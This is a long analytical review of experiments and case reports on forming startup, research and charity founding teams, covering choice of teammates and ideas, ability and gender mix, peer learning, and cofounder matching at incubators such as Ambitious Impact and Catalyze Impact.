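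Students who could choose their teammates went out into a hallway, where a bell rang every two minutes to encourage them to talk to someone new. Teams took 13 minutes to form on average. The other students learned from their mentor who their teammates were. Teams that could not choose an idea received one of 15 one-page descriptions of a problem, with a hint at a solution. The rest came up with their own idea in a guided session. Nearly all of the 310 teams had three members. Each team had 11 weekly tutorials to produce a pitch deck of up to ten slides. The groups met in separate rooms and at different times, and neither the students nor their mentors knew about the experiment.

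Forty entrepreneurs and investors then judged the decks without seeing the students' names. Three judges read each deck. They rated each project's novelty, feasibility and market potential, estimated how likely it was to succeed and how likely they were to invite the team to a meeting, and divided a pretend $1 million among the decks they had read. Boss and colleagues averaged these six measures into an index. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group's average was above that of the students who chose nothing. The adjusted figures account for the mentor, the judge, the semester and the order in which judges read the decks.

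| What the students chose | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Teammates only | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Idea only | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Based on the adjusted figures, choosing an idea would move an average deck from the 50th to about the 66th percentile of the no-choice group, if scores follow a bell curve. The estimated pretend investment in a deck rose from about $14,000 to $31,000. Choosing teammates helped half as much, and this gain was only marginally significant in the more cautious of two analyses. The gain from choosing both was small enough to be due to chance.

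If the effects of choosing teammates and choosing an idea had added up, teams that chose both would have scored 0.60 above the no-choice group. They scored 0.10 above it. Among teams that had chosen their own idea, those with randomly assigned teammates scored 0.30 higher than those who had picked each other, but among teams working on an assigned idea, those who had picked each other scored 0.20 higher. So the experiment does not show that people choose partners badly in general.

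Freedom to choose teammates mostly prevented weak decks, improving results between about the 31st and 54th percentiles of performance. Freedom to choose an idea improved results across a wider range, from about the 26th percentile to the 89th, which includes many of the better decks.

### Why full choice did not help more

Boss and colleagues tested several possible explanations by estimating how much of each gain came through an intermediate factor, such as having friends on the team. Before the course, students had named up to five people they would like to work with. On average, letting teams choose their own members added almost one link per team between a student and someone they had named. These links accounted for about 18% of the gain from choosing teammates, although the evidence for this was only marginally significant.

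A better fit between the idea and the team's interests and skills accounted for about 13% of the gain from choosing an idea. It also accounted for 58% of the gain from choosing both, though that gain may not exist.

These percentages are right only if nothing else affected both how well the idea suited the team and how good the deck was. That is a strong assumption, because the lottery decided who could choose an idea but not how well the idea suited them. Students also rated the fit after their final presentation, so a team that had enjoyed the project and done well might have remembered the idea as suiting them better than it did.

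Most of the gain from choosing an idea remains unexplained. The students' own ideas do not seem to have been better to begin with. Twenty online raters rated short descriptions of 15 chosen ideas and the 15 assigned ones about equally, though a comparison of so few ideas could have missed a modest difference. Boss and colleagues suspect that the students worked harder because they were free to choose.

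This advantage shrank when students also chose their teammates, which is harder to explain. Members of those teams were more alike in gender, field of study and time at the university, but this did not account for the drop. Boss and colleagues suggest instead that friends working on their own idea may become overconfident early on and stop looking for problems.

The students' own forecasts give this some support. Teams that had chosen both their teammates and their idea put their project's chance of success about 14 percentage points higher than teams that had chosen neither, while the judges saw no clear difference between the two groups. Teams that had chosen only one were no more confident than teams that had chosen neither.

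But students gave these forecasts at the end of the course, so we can't tell whether the confidence came before the weaker work. These teams also attended as often as the others, so there is no direct sign that they made less effort. The main measure of overconfidence is the share of a team's members who rated their chances above the judge's estimate, so a team with a worse deck will look more overconfident even if its members are no more confident than anyone else.

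A better test would give some of the full-choice teams harsh outside criticism in the third week. If overconfidence was the problem, those teams should catch up with the teams picked by lottery. If they do not, the problem might be that friends settle on an idea they all like before anyone proposes a better one.

Full choice did lower the chance of a member leaving the team by about nine percentage points. A programme that judged its matches only by whether they lasted would therefore have preferred full choice, even though the decks were worse.

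### How much the adjustments matter

The raw differences are smaller than the adjusted ones because the groups did not have the same mentors. Each "mentor" was a pair, a teaching assistant and an entrepreneur, who taught two classes a semester. There were only 23 mentors for 310 teams, so one group could easily get better teaching than another. If the best mentors happened to teach more of the students who chose nothing, those students' decks would improve, and the benefit of choosing would look smaller than it was. The adjusted figures correct for this by comparing teams that shared a mentor and decks that shared a judge.

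This correction is sensible, but it relies partly on indirect comparisons. In the third semester, for example, no mentor taught both students who chose only an idea and students who chose nothing. The analysis has to link those two groups through other mentors and other semesters, and an error in any of those links affects the result. Teams that chose only an idea can be compared directly with teams that chose both in that semester, because the same mentors taught them.

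Teams that chose only their idea scored highest with or without the adjustments, so that finding looks fairly solid. The evidence that the two freedoms undermine each other is weaker. Teams that chose both their idea and their partners gained 0.50 less than the two separate gains combined in the adjusted figures, but only 0.22 less in the raw figures. The raw gap between teams that chose only an idea and teams that chose both is 0.17, with a margin of error of roughly 0.19 even if every judge's score is treated as independent evidence. A programme should look for a replication in another setting before it stops people from choosing their partners.

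### Mixing abilities and genders

Two experiments in Amsterdam varied who was on the team instead of who chose the members. First-year international business students at the Amsterdam College of Applied Sciences spend about a fifth of their time for a year running a small company in teams of about 12. They sell shares at €20 each, make and market a product such as umbrellas, pay real taxes, and then close the company.

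Hoogendoorn, Parker and van Praag (2014), in *Ability Dispersion and Team Performance*, gave 573 of these students a 20-minute, 36-puzzle test of abstract reasoning and used the scores to form 49 teams. They divided each class into quarters by score. They split some classes into a stronger half and a weaker half. In others, they combined the best and worst quarters into one team and the two middle quarters into another. Within these limits, they assigned students at random.

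Hoogendoorn, Oosterbeek and van Praag ran a similar experiment a year earlier, with 550 students in 45 teams (*The Impact of Gender Diversity on the Performance of Business Teams*, 2013). They varied the share of women across teams and obtained accounts from 43 of the companies.

The table gives average results from both. The spread of ability is the standard deviation of a team's test scores divided by the team's average score.

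| Teams | Number | Average sales | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low spread of ability (below 0.15) | 12 | €714 | −€94 |
| Moderate spread (0.15 to 0.30) | 24 | €1,140 | €115 |
| High spread (above 0.30) | 13 | €636 | −€37 |
| Under 40% women | 23 | €698 | −€104 |
| 40% to 60% women | 13 | €1,209 | €17 |
| Over 60% women | 7 | €609 | −€116 |

Teams with a moderate spread of ability, about 0.25, did best. In a team with an average score, this spread would put most members between 14 and 23 correct answers. Raising the spread from 0.20 to 0.25 increased profit by about €200, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.30 lowered profit by about as much. The pattern held for profit when the analysis gave less weight to extreme results, but it was no longer significant for sales. Moderately mixed teams also dismissed fewer of their members.

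A team's average ability had no clear effect on its results. The published version, *Smart or diverse start-up teams?* (2017), calls this striking, and it seems to contradict Kremer's O-ring theory, in which better workers raise output and a single weak one does great damage. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each additional correct answer in a team's average was associated with about €20 more profit, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of €30 to a gain of €70. Teams typically differed from the average by about 2.5 answers. At €70 per answer, that difference would be worth about €175, nearly as much as the benefit of getting the spread of ability right. A team of 12 can also give its weakest members work where they do little harm, which a pair can't do.

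*Ability Dispersion and Team Performance* has explained the result differently in three versions. An earlier version proposed that mixed teams know more but find it harder to stop members from shirking. The 2017 version proposes that able members solve problems while others do routine work. The 2014 version uses a model in which people prefer to work with others of similar ability, so a mixed team splits into small groups that take on different tasks. Each group uses the best of its members' attempts. If one attempt at the most valuable task is worth 1 on average, the better of two attempts is worth 1.5, so two people should split up if one attempt at a second task is worth more than 0.5. With more people, a moderate number of groups works best if the tasks differ moderately in value.

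All three explanations fit the result, and the experiment did not record which tasks each student performed, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. This matters to a programme that wants to apply the finding to pairs. A pair with a spread of 0.25 would match someone who solved about 14 puzzles with someone who solved about 23. There would be little reason to do that deliberately if the benefit comes from having enough people to share routine work.

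The gender experiment has a similar gap. Raising the share of women from 30% to 40%, or about one person in a team of 12, increased sales by roughly €225. Hoogendoorn, Oosterbeek and van Praag looked for the cause in the teams' skills, learning, conflicts, friendships, decision-making and products, and in how closely members monitored each other, but none of these varied with the share of women. In an earlier draft, they had reported that members of mixed teams monitored each other more and that balanced teams also beat mostly female ones. In the published version, they found no support for the first claim and had too few mostly female teams to be sure of the second.

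A pair of founders can only be all male, all female or evenly mixed. The experiment had no all-male teams because the college did not want single-sex teams, so its results can't show how all-male teams compare with evenly mixed ones, which is what a programme that pairs founders would most need to know.

Other kinds of diversity may hurt teams, as ethnic diversity did in the Harvard Business School course. In the year when a computer formed the teams, Calder-Wang and colleagues found that a team one standard deviation more diverse ranked about nine percentile points lower. In the three years when students chose their own teams, the gap was about three points. They also mention preliminary evidence from Amsterdam that mixing students of Dutch and foreign descent worsened results, in contrast to the benefit of mixing men and women.

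The smaller penalty at Harvard does not show that teams did better overall when they chose their own members, because the course scored teams largely by their rank within the year, and some team must come first and another last however they form. Hamburg's judges scored decks from all four groups together, so those scores can be used to compare assigned teams with chosen ones.

### From student teams to cofounders

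Dahlander and Ihl (2016) explained in *Choosing Team Members versus Ideas*, their registered plan for the Hamburg experiment, that some startup programmes deliberately assign people and topics to get better combinations than founders would choose for themselves. They wanted to know whether this works, but their experiment assigned people at random. It therefore tested what happens when students lose the choice, not whether experienced staff choose well.

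Charity Entrepreneurship's staff recommend teams after watching participants work together for five weeks, an approach unlike that of any of the four Hamburg groups. If randomly assigned teammates can do better than chosen ones, informed staff might pick better teams still, but they might also favour people who impress them for reasons that have little to do with working well together. To test this, a programme could have its staff recommend a partner for everyone, then use a lottery to decide who follows the recommendation and who chooses freely.

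Entrepreneurs First looks more like the group that chose both, since its participants pick their own partners and ideas. But they have eight weeks to choose, mostly among strangers, and they can leave. The Hamburg students took 13 minutes, often picked people they already knew, and were expected to stay together until the end of the course.

Being unable to leave a team removes much of what a cohort offers. In the earlier example, Hanna gained from trying a stranger only because she could go back to her friend if it went badly. The Hamburg experiment measures how good people's first choices are, and the people who run cohorts expect many of those choices to be wrong.

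Splitting up was even harder in Amsterdam. A team could dismiss a member only with a two-thirds vote and the professor's consent, and the dismissed student lost a fifth of the year's credits. In the gender experiment, about half the teams dismissed someone at least once. Only six students in each experiment switched teams. The teams therefore stayed close to what the researchers had designed, which is good for the experiments, but the results include the harm from bad matches that a split after a trial period would have ended.

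The students also differ from people who apply to a cohort. They had to take the course, whereas Hanna gave up a salary. If choosing an idea helps mainly by making people care about their work, it may add less for someone who already cares a lot. But choosing could also matter more, because a founder with a strong idea might refuse to join a programme that assigned her a different one. Selective programmes probably admit people whose abilities vary less than those of first-year students, so the spread of ability that worked best in Amsterdam may be wider than any a programme could create.

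Boss and colleagues call pitch decks a "noisy predictor" of business success. The decks are still fairly close to what an investment committee sees after eight weeks, though a committee also meets the founders. Decks are much less useful for judging whether a partnership will last. About a quarter of funded pairs on Carta lose a founder within four years, but the Hamburg teams finished after 11 weeks and the Amsterdam companies closed after a year. None of these experiments followed teams long enough to observe disputes over pay, control or a change of direction in an established company.

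In research, the closest equivalent of a pitch deck is a grant proposal. Choosing an idea raised the judges' ratings of novelty more than their ratings of feasibility, and the gain in feasibility was not significant. That is some reason to let future research leads choose their own question, which they need to practice anyway because choosing a direction is a large part of the job. It is also some reason for them to work with someone outside their circle of friends, who may be less willing to agree that the question is good. But the judges in Hamburg were looking for a business worth funding. A research question can sound novel and promising in ten slides and still produce nothing useful, and it may take a partner who knows the field well to see why.

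## Experiments on learning from peers and on forming research collaborations

The student experiments measured what teams produced, so a weak student with strong teammates could get a good result without learning anything. A programme meant to develop research leads needs people to become more capable themselves, and to stay that way if the pair splits up. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which founders or students spent time with peers they had not chosen.

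### Two days with another founder

*When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues, 2018) studied 100 founders of Indian technology companies at a three-day retreat in Mysore. Before the retreat, the founders reported how often they set goals with their team, reviewed employees' performance, gave direct feedback and set clear expectations for projects. They were then paired at random. For two days, partners discussed how to manage people, grow and compete, and advised each other on a checklist of changes to make after the retreat.

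Founders did better if their partner was a more active manager. A partner who did these management tasks roughly weekly instead of monthly raised a company's chance of surviving the next two years from 75% to 85%. It also raised the company's size by 28%, or about 2.5 people for the median company of nine. Closed companies were counted as having no employees, so for a company of nine, the higher chance of survival could account for much of the 28%.

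All 100 founders in the experiment had a partner, so it can't show whether a founder should expect to gain anything from being paired at random. Companies whose founders had a clearly active partner grew to about 11 employees on average, while those whose founders had a clearly passive one shrank to about four. Because the second group shrank, some of the gap may come from bad advice.

The founders seem to have learned specifically about management. When Chatterji and colleagues interviewed 90 of them later that year, those with more active partners used more words such as "team" and "feedback" to describe what they had changed. The partner's MBA, funding or company age did not explain the result. But nobody tested the founders' skills, and a founder can copy weekly meetings without becoming a better judge of people. A research lead would also have to learn things that are harder to put on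 a checklist, such as which questions are worth a year's work.

The partner made little difference to the 23 founders who had an MBA. Founders who had been through an incubator or accelerator also seemed to respond less, though that result was less certain. These founders may have known enough already, or trusted the advice less. Many researchers have had no management training, so they might respond more like the other founders. The effect was about twice as large for partners who lived in the same city, which suggests that they kept in touch after the retreat, but there were only ten such pairs.

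### Classmates who had already founded a company

Peers can also teach people which companies not to start. *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2013) studied students who graduated from Harvard Business School between 1997 and 2004. The school divides students into sections that take all their first-year classes together. The computer program that formed the sections balanced them on traits such as gender and home region, but not on whether students had founded a company. As a result, some sections had no former founders, while in others at least a tenth of the students were former founders.

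In sections with more former founders, fewer of the other students started a business after graduating. Where the share of former founders was one standard deviation higher, the proportion who did so was about one percentage point lower, a drop of more than a quarter. The whole drop came from unsuccessful ventures, and the number of successful ones did not clearly change.

Lerner and Malmendier think that former founders probably helped their classmates spot flaws in particular ideas. If they had put people off entrepreneurship in general, fewer classmates should have taken the optional entrepreneurship courses, but enrolment did not change. It also made no difference whether the former founders' own companies had succeeded. However, nobody recorded the conversations, and the main analysis covers only 60 sections, in each of which an average of only about three students later founded a company.

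Dropping weak ideas early is close to a skill that research leads need, because it leaves time for better ones. If a programme were judged only by the number of new organisations, this benefit would look like a failure. But the classmates who helped had founded companies before, and a pair of first-time founders would lack that experience.

### Neighbouring teams and existing friends

*Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance* (Hasan and Koning, 2019) reports an experiment that tested whether teams at a startup bootcamp learned from those working nearby. Among teams with no existing connections to others at the bootcamp, those whose neighbours performed one standard deviation better built prototypes that were two-thirds of a standard deviation better. Teams with many existing connections spent less time with their neighbours, and their results did not depend on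 who those neighbours were.

These connections were with people on other teams, so the result is not evidence that strangers make better cofounders. People who arrived with many contacts may also have differed in other ways, such as needing less help. The experiment still suggests that a cohort of strangers may learn more from one another than a cohort full of old colleagues. Some of what they pass on may be ideas. *Field experiments in networks, innovation and entrepreneurship*, a dissertation on a three-week bootcamp, reports that teams whose networks were richer in ideas received better ratings from their peers.

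However, existing friends can help people act on what they learn. In *Friendship at Work*, Field, Jayachandran and colleagues (2015) offered two days of business counselling to randomly chosen customers of India's largest women's bank, and invited some of them to bring a friend. The counselling had a significant immediate effect only on those who came with a friend. Four months later, these women were more likely to have taken out business loans, and they reported higher household incomes. The gains were larger among women from groups that restrict women's movement, so the friend may have mattered mainly as support under those restrictions, which few applicants to a London cohort face.

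Rearranging people will not necessarily raise everyone's performance. If strong neighbours help as much as weak ones hurt, moving a strong team from one group to another helps the second as much as it harms the first. But if some people respond more than others, as founders without an MBA did in Mysore, a programme could gain overall by giving the best partners to those who would learn the most.

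### Learning from a cofounder

None of these experiments tested learning from a cofounder. The founders in Mysore went back to separate companies, where each had to apply the advice, whereas Hanna can leave the selling to Marta. Hanna could therefore learn more about selling from two days with an adviser than from two years with a cofounder. But cofounders see each other work every day and see the results of each other's decisions, so Hanna might learn a lot without trying.

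Becker, Ebbers and Engel (2023) come closest to comparing cofounders with other peers. They followed entrepreneurs through a five-month accelerator and found that passion for founding spread more strongly between teammates than between other peers, but found no such effect for passion for inventing. The finding concerns passion, not skill, so it shows at most that teammates can influence each other more than other peers do.

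To test directly whether people learn from their partners, a programme could assign partners by lottery for a three-month project, and a year later ask everyone to do a task in their partner's specialty without help. If people who had worked with a good seller sold better than people who had worked with another engineer, they had probably learned to sell from their partner. For researchers, the task could be to write a plan for a new project, which judges would score without knowing who had worked with whom.

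### Ninety minutes at Harvard Medical School

Chance partly determines which researchers meet and can learn from each other. Students in Harvard Business School's business plan contest could choose teammates from their whole year, but Lerner and Malmendier found that 33% of the pairs within teams came from the same section. They would have expected 9% or 10% if students had ignored sections.

*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested at Harvard Medical School whether a much briefer meeting could lead researchers to collaborate. About 400 researchers each attended one of three evening events about $50,000 grants for medical imaging projects. A lottery assigned them to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters describing their idea and what they needed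 to make it work while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so the main difference between people who had shared a room and people who hadn't was the chance to talk.

Two researchers who had shared a room had a 0.28% chance of applying for a grant together, compared with 0.16% for two who had attended on the same night but in different rooms. This 75% increase amounts to very few partnerships, since 19 pairs from the same room applied together and about 11 would have done so anyway. Boudreau and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the increase at 4% to 112%. That looks too optimistic, because their main estimate was significant only at the 10% level, so a 95% interval should include zero.

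A matching cohort of 40 people contains 780 possible pairs, so at these rates one such evening would raise the expected number of partnerships from about one to about two. A real cohort should form many more partnerships, since its members spend weeks together and have come to find a partner. Two-thirds of the applications included only one person from the events, so most of the Harvard researchers apparently had other people to work with.

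The grants were for work that needed both imaging specialists and doctors who understood the medical problems, much as a startup needs both a builder and a seller. But sharing a room had no larger effect on such pairs than on others. The clearest effect was among researchers in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists, whose chance of applying together rose from 0.35% to an estimated 0.94%. An earlier version of the study, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, also reported larger effects for previous coauthors and for pairs that included a woman, but neither difference was significant in the published version. With only 19 pairs to divide up, subgroup results can easily change.

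The meetings may have increased the number of applications but not their quality. In an initial analysis, reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between applications from pairs who had shared a room and those from other pairs.

### What the meetings led to

In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) tracked six years of publications by 306 of the Harvard researchers. On average, pairs who had shared a room published no more papers together than pairs who had not. The extra grant applications may not have led to joint papers, or there may have been too few of them to affect the average.

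Lane and colleagues nevertheless report a benefit for some pairs. They estimate that talking face to face led to about 1.2 more joint papers when two researchers' clinical areas partly overlapped, and about one fewer when they worked in the same area. Electronic badges recorded who talked to whom. Because people choose whom they talk to, the analysis used the room lottery to estimate the effect of talking.

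These estimates are weaker than they look. The range for partly overlapping pairs runs from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more, so there may have been no gain. Only 1.9% of pairs counted as partly overlapping, which required at least one of the two to have proposed a project covering two clinical areas. About 4% of proposals did, so the result may depend on about a dozen people. Researchers in the same area who talked may well have avoided citing a rival, but the size of the estimated effect can't be right, because the method predicts that they would cite each other minus 2.2 times.

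The follow-up also found some evidence that researchers learned from each other. Librarians and software label medical papers with standard subject terms, so Lane and colleagues could check whether each researcher in a pair later published on subjects that only the other had covered before. Among pairs who already had a moderate number of subjects in common, being in the same room raised the proportion of their later terms that came from each other by about 0.4 percentage points. For those who talked, the estimated rise was from 4.1% to 7.7%, or about six new terms per person. The proportion did not clearly change for pairs with few or many subjects in common.

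Taking up a subject doesn't make a researcher good at it. The paper also tests two kinds of similarity against several outcomes, so a pattern like this could appear by chance. If the pattern is real, 90 minutes with a stranger whose interests partly overlap with a researcher's own can change what that researcher works on.

Repeated contact may do more than a single evening together. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and a colleague studied chemists before and after travel between them became cheaper. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lower travel costs boost scientific collaboration* (2018), reports more high-quality and novel projects after the change, and more projects that combined knowledge from different subfields. Strong scientists in weaker local environments benefited most. For alignment research, this suggests looking for capable people far from the main research centres, since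 they probably have the fewest good partners nearby.

### What publications show about research partners

Studies of published papers cover far more teams than any experiment, but the teammates chose each other. In *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) used 24 million articles and 3.9 million American patents to study whether a team's impact depends more on its stronger or weaker members. They tracked people across their collaborations and gave each a score based on citations. Teams had more impact than people working alone, but a team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' scores, which is pulled towards the lowest. If one researcher scores 10 and the other 2, their ordinary average is 6, but their harmonic average is 2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/2) = 3.3, so they would be expected to do much worse than two researchers who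 each score 6.

This resembles the O-ring theory, in which one weak worker does great damage, but it does not mean that a training programme should keep strong researchers away from weaker ones. A supervisor who writes a paper with a student may get fewer citations than she would with an equal, but the student may go on to lead a group, a benefit that the paper's citations don't measure. A leading researcher may also give junior coauthors less of her time, or her less promising ideas, which would make weaker partners look more harmful than they are.

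Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied team size across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*. They treated a paper as disruptive if later work cited it without also citing the earlier papers it had built on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams. This is a mild argument for starting a research group with two people instead of six, but not for pairing researchers who would otherwise work alone.

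Citations leave out much of what a funder of research leads would want to know. They miss projects that produced nothing. An author list does not show who chose the question or kept the work going, so a successful joint paper can't show whether either author could lead. Citations also take years to build up, and work in a crowded field can attract more of them than equally good work in a neglected one. Much alignment research appears in blog posts and company reports, which citation databases cover poorly.

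Publication records would be more useful if programmes that assigned partners by lottery tracked people after their pairs split up. Researchers could then see whether people who had worked with strong partners later did better work, either alone or with someone new.

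## Case reports from charities and AI safety organisations

Charities and AI safety groups resemble alignment research groups more closely than startups do, because most of them depend on funders and cannot measure their progress by sales. Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, has the longest record of matching founders for such organisations, and still runs its main programme under the old name. Ambitious Impact (2026) says it has launched more than 50 organisations, which have raised over $68 million according to its call for 2026 applicants.

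### How Ambitious Impact pairs people

During the five weeks of changing pairs, participants do two projects a day, so each person could complete about 50 before the staff recommend teams. In a cohort of 15, that would be enough for each person to work with every other participant three times.

By the end, each participant usually has a few favourite combinations of partner and idea. This could prevent the problem gregario had at Entrepreneur First, where two people got on well but could not agree on what to work on.

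Changing partners may also teach people about themselves. *Why experienced founders should still consider incubators* compares it to a dance class, where people who swap partners discover which of their mistakes a partner had been making up for. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if it is right, people learn only while they keep changing partners, because once Hanna chose Marta as her cofounder, Marta would start making up for Hanna's mistakes again.

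A larger share of participants become founders at Charity Entrepreneurship than at Entrepreneurs First. Its *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* reports about ten charities and 30 trainees a year. If each charity has two founders, about two-thirds of trainees start one, compared with a quarter to a third of participants at Entrepreneurs First. Better matching may be part of the reason, but so may the researched ideas and funder network that Charity Entrepreneurship provides.

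Selection seems to matter a great deal. Charity Entrepreneurship estimates that the top fifth of its founders produce most of the impact, and says its vetting of applicants correlates at about 0.7 with how their charities are doing two years later. If half the founders score highly and half the charities do well, a correlation of 0.7 means 85% of the high scorers' charities do well, compared with 15% of the others.

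Charity Entrepreneurship does not appear to have published the data behind this figure. If it comes from 30 charities, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.45 and 0.85. Staff may also have given more help to the founders they rated highly, or judged those founders' charities more kindly.

A correlation of 0.7 would account for about half the variation in results, leaving the other half to the partner, the idea, luck and other factors. Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* still calls cofounder matching "particularly important" among the services the organisation offers. But better matching could not make up for a shortage of strong applicants. Charity Entrepreneurship guessed that training 50 founders a year instead of 30 might raise total impact by only a fifth.

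### Founders who leave after two years

One of these charities, Spiro, brings tuberculosis screening and preventive medicine to families in Pakistan. Two founders launched it in November 2023. Two and a half years later, Spiro (2026) reported that one of them, Rox Heston, had left after a three-month handover, by which time the charity was running substantial programmes. In August 2026 it met a $512,000 fundraising goal to expand from seven districts towards 30. The remaining founder, Habiba, lists the charity's dependence on her as a risk and says her capacity limits the charity because everything still goes through her.

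A reader who runs another incubator asked what could have kept the second founder from leaving so soon. Habiba questioned whether keeping her should have been the aim. A few of Ambitious Impact's early organisations kept the same two founders for a long time. More recently, some have done very well with only one founder from the start, and in others one founder left after about two years, apparently to the organisation's benefit. Habiba argued that by then it may make more sense for one leader to build a team of executives. She acknowledged that some founders leave because of conflict or at a bad time.

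If she is right, a cofounder may be most valuable at the beginning, when two people have to work out what the organisation is for. Habiba described Spiro's first year similarly. The same could be true of a research group if choosing a direction is the hardest part. But research groups often have to choose a new direction later, and a lead whose cofounder has left would have to do so without that cofounder's help.

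In the same discussion, a coaching service that has worked with 40 or 50 charity founders commented that almost all of them thought, looking back, that their breakups with cofounders had happened too slowly. In nearly every case that seemed preventable, the founders had hidden their unhappiness until it turned into resentment, and more agreeable founders were at greater risk. The service advised incubators to make it easy for cofounders to part quickly, but also to prioritise choosing and pairing founders above everything else, because founders can fix most other mistakes themselves.

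This fits the theory that early splits save time. But the 40 or 50 are all the founders the service has worked with, and it is unclear from the comment how many had been through a breakup. Founders who seek coaching may have had more trouble than most. An early exit also looks better in hindsight, because founders whose partnership failed know how it ended, and pairs who nearly split but recovered would not count as breakups.

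The service also warned that founders rarely criticise a former partner in public, since this would harm their careers. Public accounts will therefore make conflict look rarer than it is. Counting departures would at least avoid relying on the reasons people give, but Ambitious Impact does not appear to have published how many of its pairs are still together. At the rate in Carta's data, about 13 of 50 pairs would lose a founder by year four. Habiba wrote of "a bunch" of organisations that had lost a founder at around two years, which could mean a rate well above or well below Carta's.

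Ambitious Impact is becoming less committed to pairing generalists. When it began recruiting specialists, it said it would most likely match each with a generalist, but would also consider a solo founder or two specialists whose skills fitted exceptionally well.

### An alignment data company that never started

In April 2022, Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, went to a London conference looking for people to start a company that would provide better human data for alignment research. This data consists of examples and judgements that people produce to train or test AI. Six of those interested decided to choose the founders from among themselves. One of them, Patrick Gruban (2022), described the seven-week process that followed and published the results of a survey of all six.

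They first answered about 50 questions for potential cofounders and discussed their answers in one-to-one calls. No pair ruled itself out. Over the next five weeks, each person worked online with a different partner each week for 45 minutes, so each of the 15 possible pairs had one session. Nobody had prepared any tasks, so the pairs spent some sessions inventing tasks for one another. They finished with a weekend in London, in an office that Charity Entrepreneurship lent them.

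At the start of that weekend, two of the six said they were not currently considering becoming founders, and a third wanted to pursue a different idea. On the second afternoon, everyone revealed their preferences. Three people still wanted to found the company, and two of them wanted the same partner. After more conversations, he chose one of the two, mainly because he already knew that person and had worked with them.

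So a process meant to test new partnerships ended with two people who had already worked together pairing up. The other possible partners weren't necessarily worse, since a single 45-minute session on an invented task could hardly show as much as the two had learned by working together before. If none of the six had worked together before, they would have had to choose on very little evidence or keep looking. Ambitious Impact gives its participants far more joint work on which to base their choice.

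Participants also gave the questionnaire the lowest average rating of any step, 2.3 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the one-to-one conversations in London. One participant said that many of the answers agreed, which made them less useful for choosing between people. This supports the view at Entrepreneurs First that shared values reveal little about how well two people will work together, at least within a community whose members mostly want the same things. But the ratings measure only what participants found helpful, and a dull question about money could still prevent a dispute years later.

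All six rated the outcome as good. The chosen pair then spent about six weeks on the project, mostly interviewing alignment researchers who might use the data, and decided not to go ahead. Siméon Campos, another of the six, thought the group's big mistake was to match founders before anyone had done these interviews, because most of the group had only a vague idea of the work. Interviews in the first week would have given the pairs real work to do together, and might have ended the project before anyone had to choose a partner.

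Dropping the company may have been a good decision, and nothing in Gruban's account suggests that the partnership caused it. Still, as one participant suggested, the group could have saved time by asking earlier who wanted to be a founder.

### Catalyze Impact's pilot

Catalyze Impact planned an incubator for AI safety research organisations, similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's. In its funding proposal, it asked for $635,000 to host up to 20 people. It planned to reduce the risk of bad matches partly by admitting people who were easy to work with. If the coaching service is right about agreeable founders, this could prevent some quarrels but make others harder to notice.

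By mid-2024, Catalyze Impact had raised about $130,000, which it said was enough for an adjusted version of the pilot. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Catalyze told applicants that in the first phase, participants would test possible partners by working on joint projects online. Participants and staff would then decide whether each pair should continue to a second phase in London.

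Catalyze Impact (2025) reports that more than 200 people applied and that the pilot incubated 11 organisations. The table compares the proposal's targets with what Catalyze later reported. "No figure" means Catalyze does not appear to have published one.

| Target in the proposal | Reported result |
|---|---|
| At least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs take part | 16 founders named, with no breakdown by type |
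| At least three in five participants still work with a cofounder from the programme four months after it ends | No figure |
| At least 30% of organisations each raise over $1 million within a year | Early funding for three organisations: nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine learning conferences | No figure |
| Over 80% of graduates would recommend the programme | No figure for this question |
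| Participants make 20 useful new contacts on average | No figure |

The cofounder target is the most relevant to matching, and it can be roughly checked against the list of organisations. When Catalyze Impact introduced the 11 organisations, four had two or three founders and seven had one. This is surprising because the programme expected people to enter its second phase with a partner. Catalyze may have relaxed that rule, or some partners may have left. An organisation with a single named founder could still have other people working on it. Live Theory, for example, wanted money to support about four people who were already giving it much of their time.

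The four teams contained nine of the 16 founders, or 56%. Two of the solo founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, later started Coordinal Research together, which raises the share to 11 of 16, or 69%. Both figures are close to the 60% target, but they don't measure the same thing as the target. Some of these teams may have existed before the programme, and counting participants who founded nothing would lower the share.

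Catalyze has published direct evidence of matching for only one team, Coordinal. Mehta said cofounder matching contributed directly to its founding, alongside mentorship and networking. But both founders had been through the MATS training programme, so they may already have known each other. Anywhere from none to five teams in the pilot could therefore have formed between strangers.

Catalyze had mainly planned to match researchers with entrepreneurs, but at Coordinal, Mehta and Thibodeau were both technical people who had arrived at nearly the same idea, using AI to automate alignment research. They may have gained more from combining two similar projects than from covering each other's weaknesses. One case can't show which kind of match works better, but it is a reason not to require a generalist on every team.

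Catalyze Impact's best-known result is that its programme saved founders 11 months on average, but it has described this result in two ways. In its results report, Catalyze wrote that participants estimated an average acceleration of about 11 months. It later wrote that the programme had either made it possible for participants to found their organisation or accelerated their progress by 11 months. No number of months can represent participants who would never have started without the programme, so if Catalyze left them out, the average covers only the other participants.

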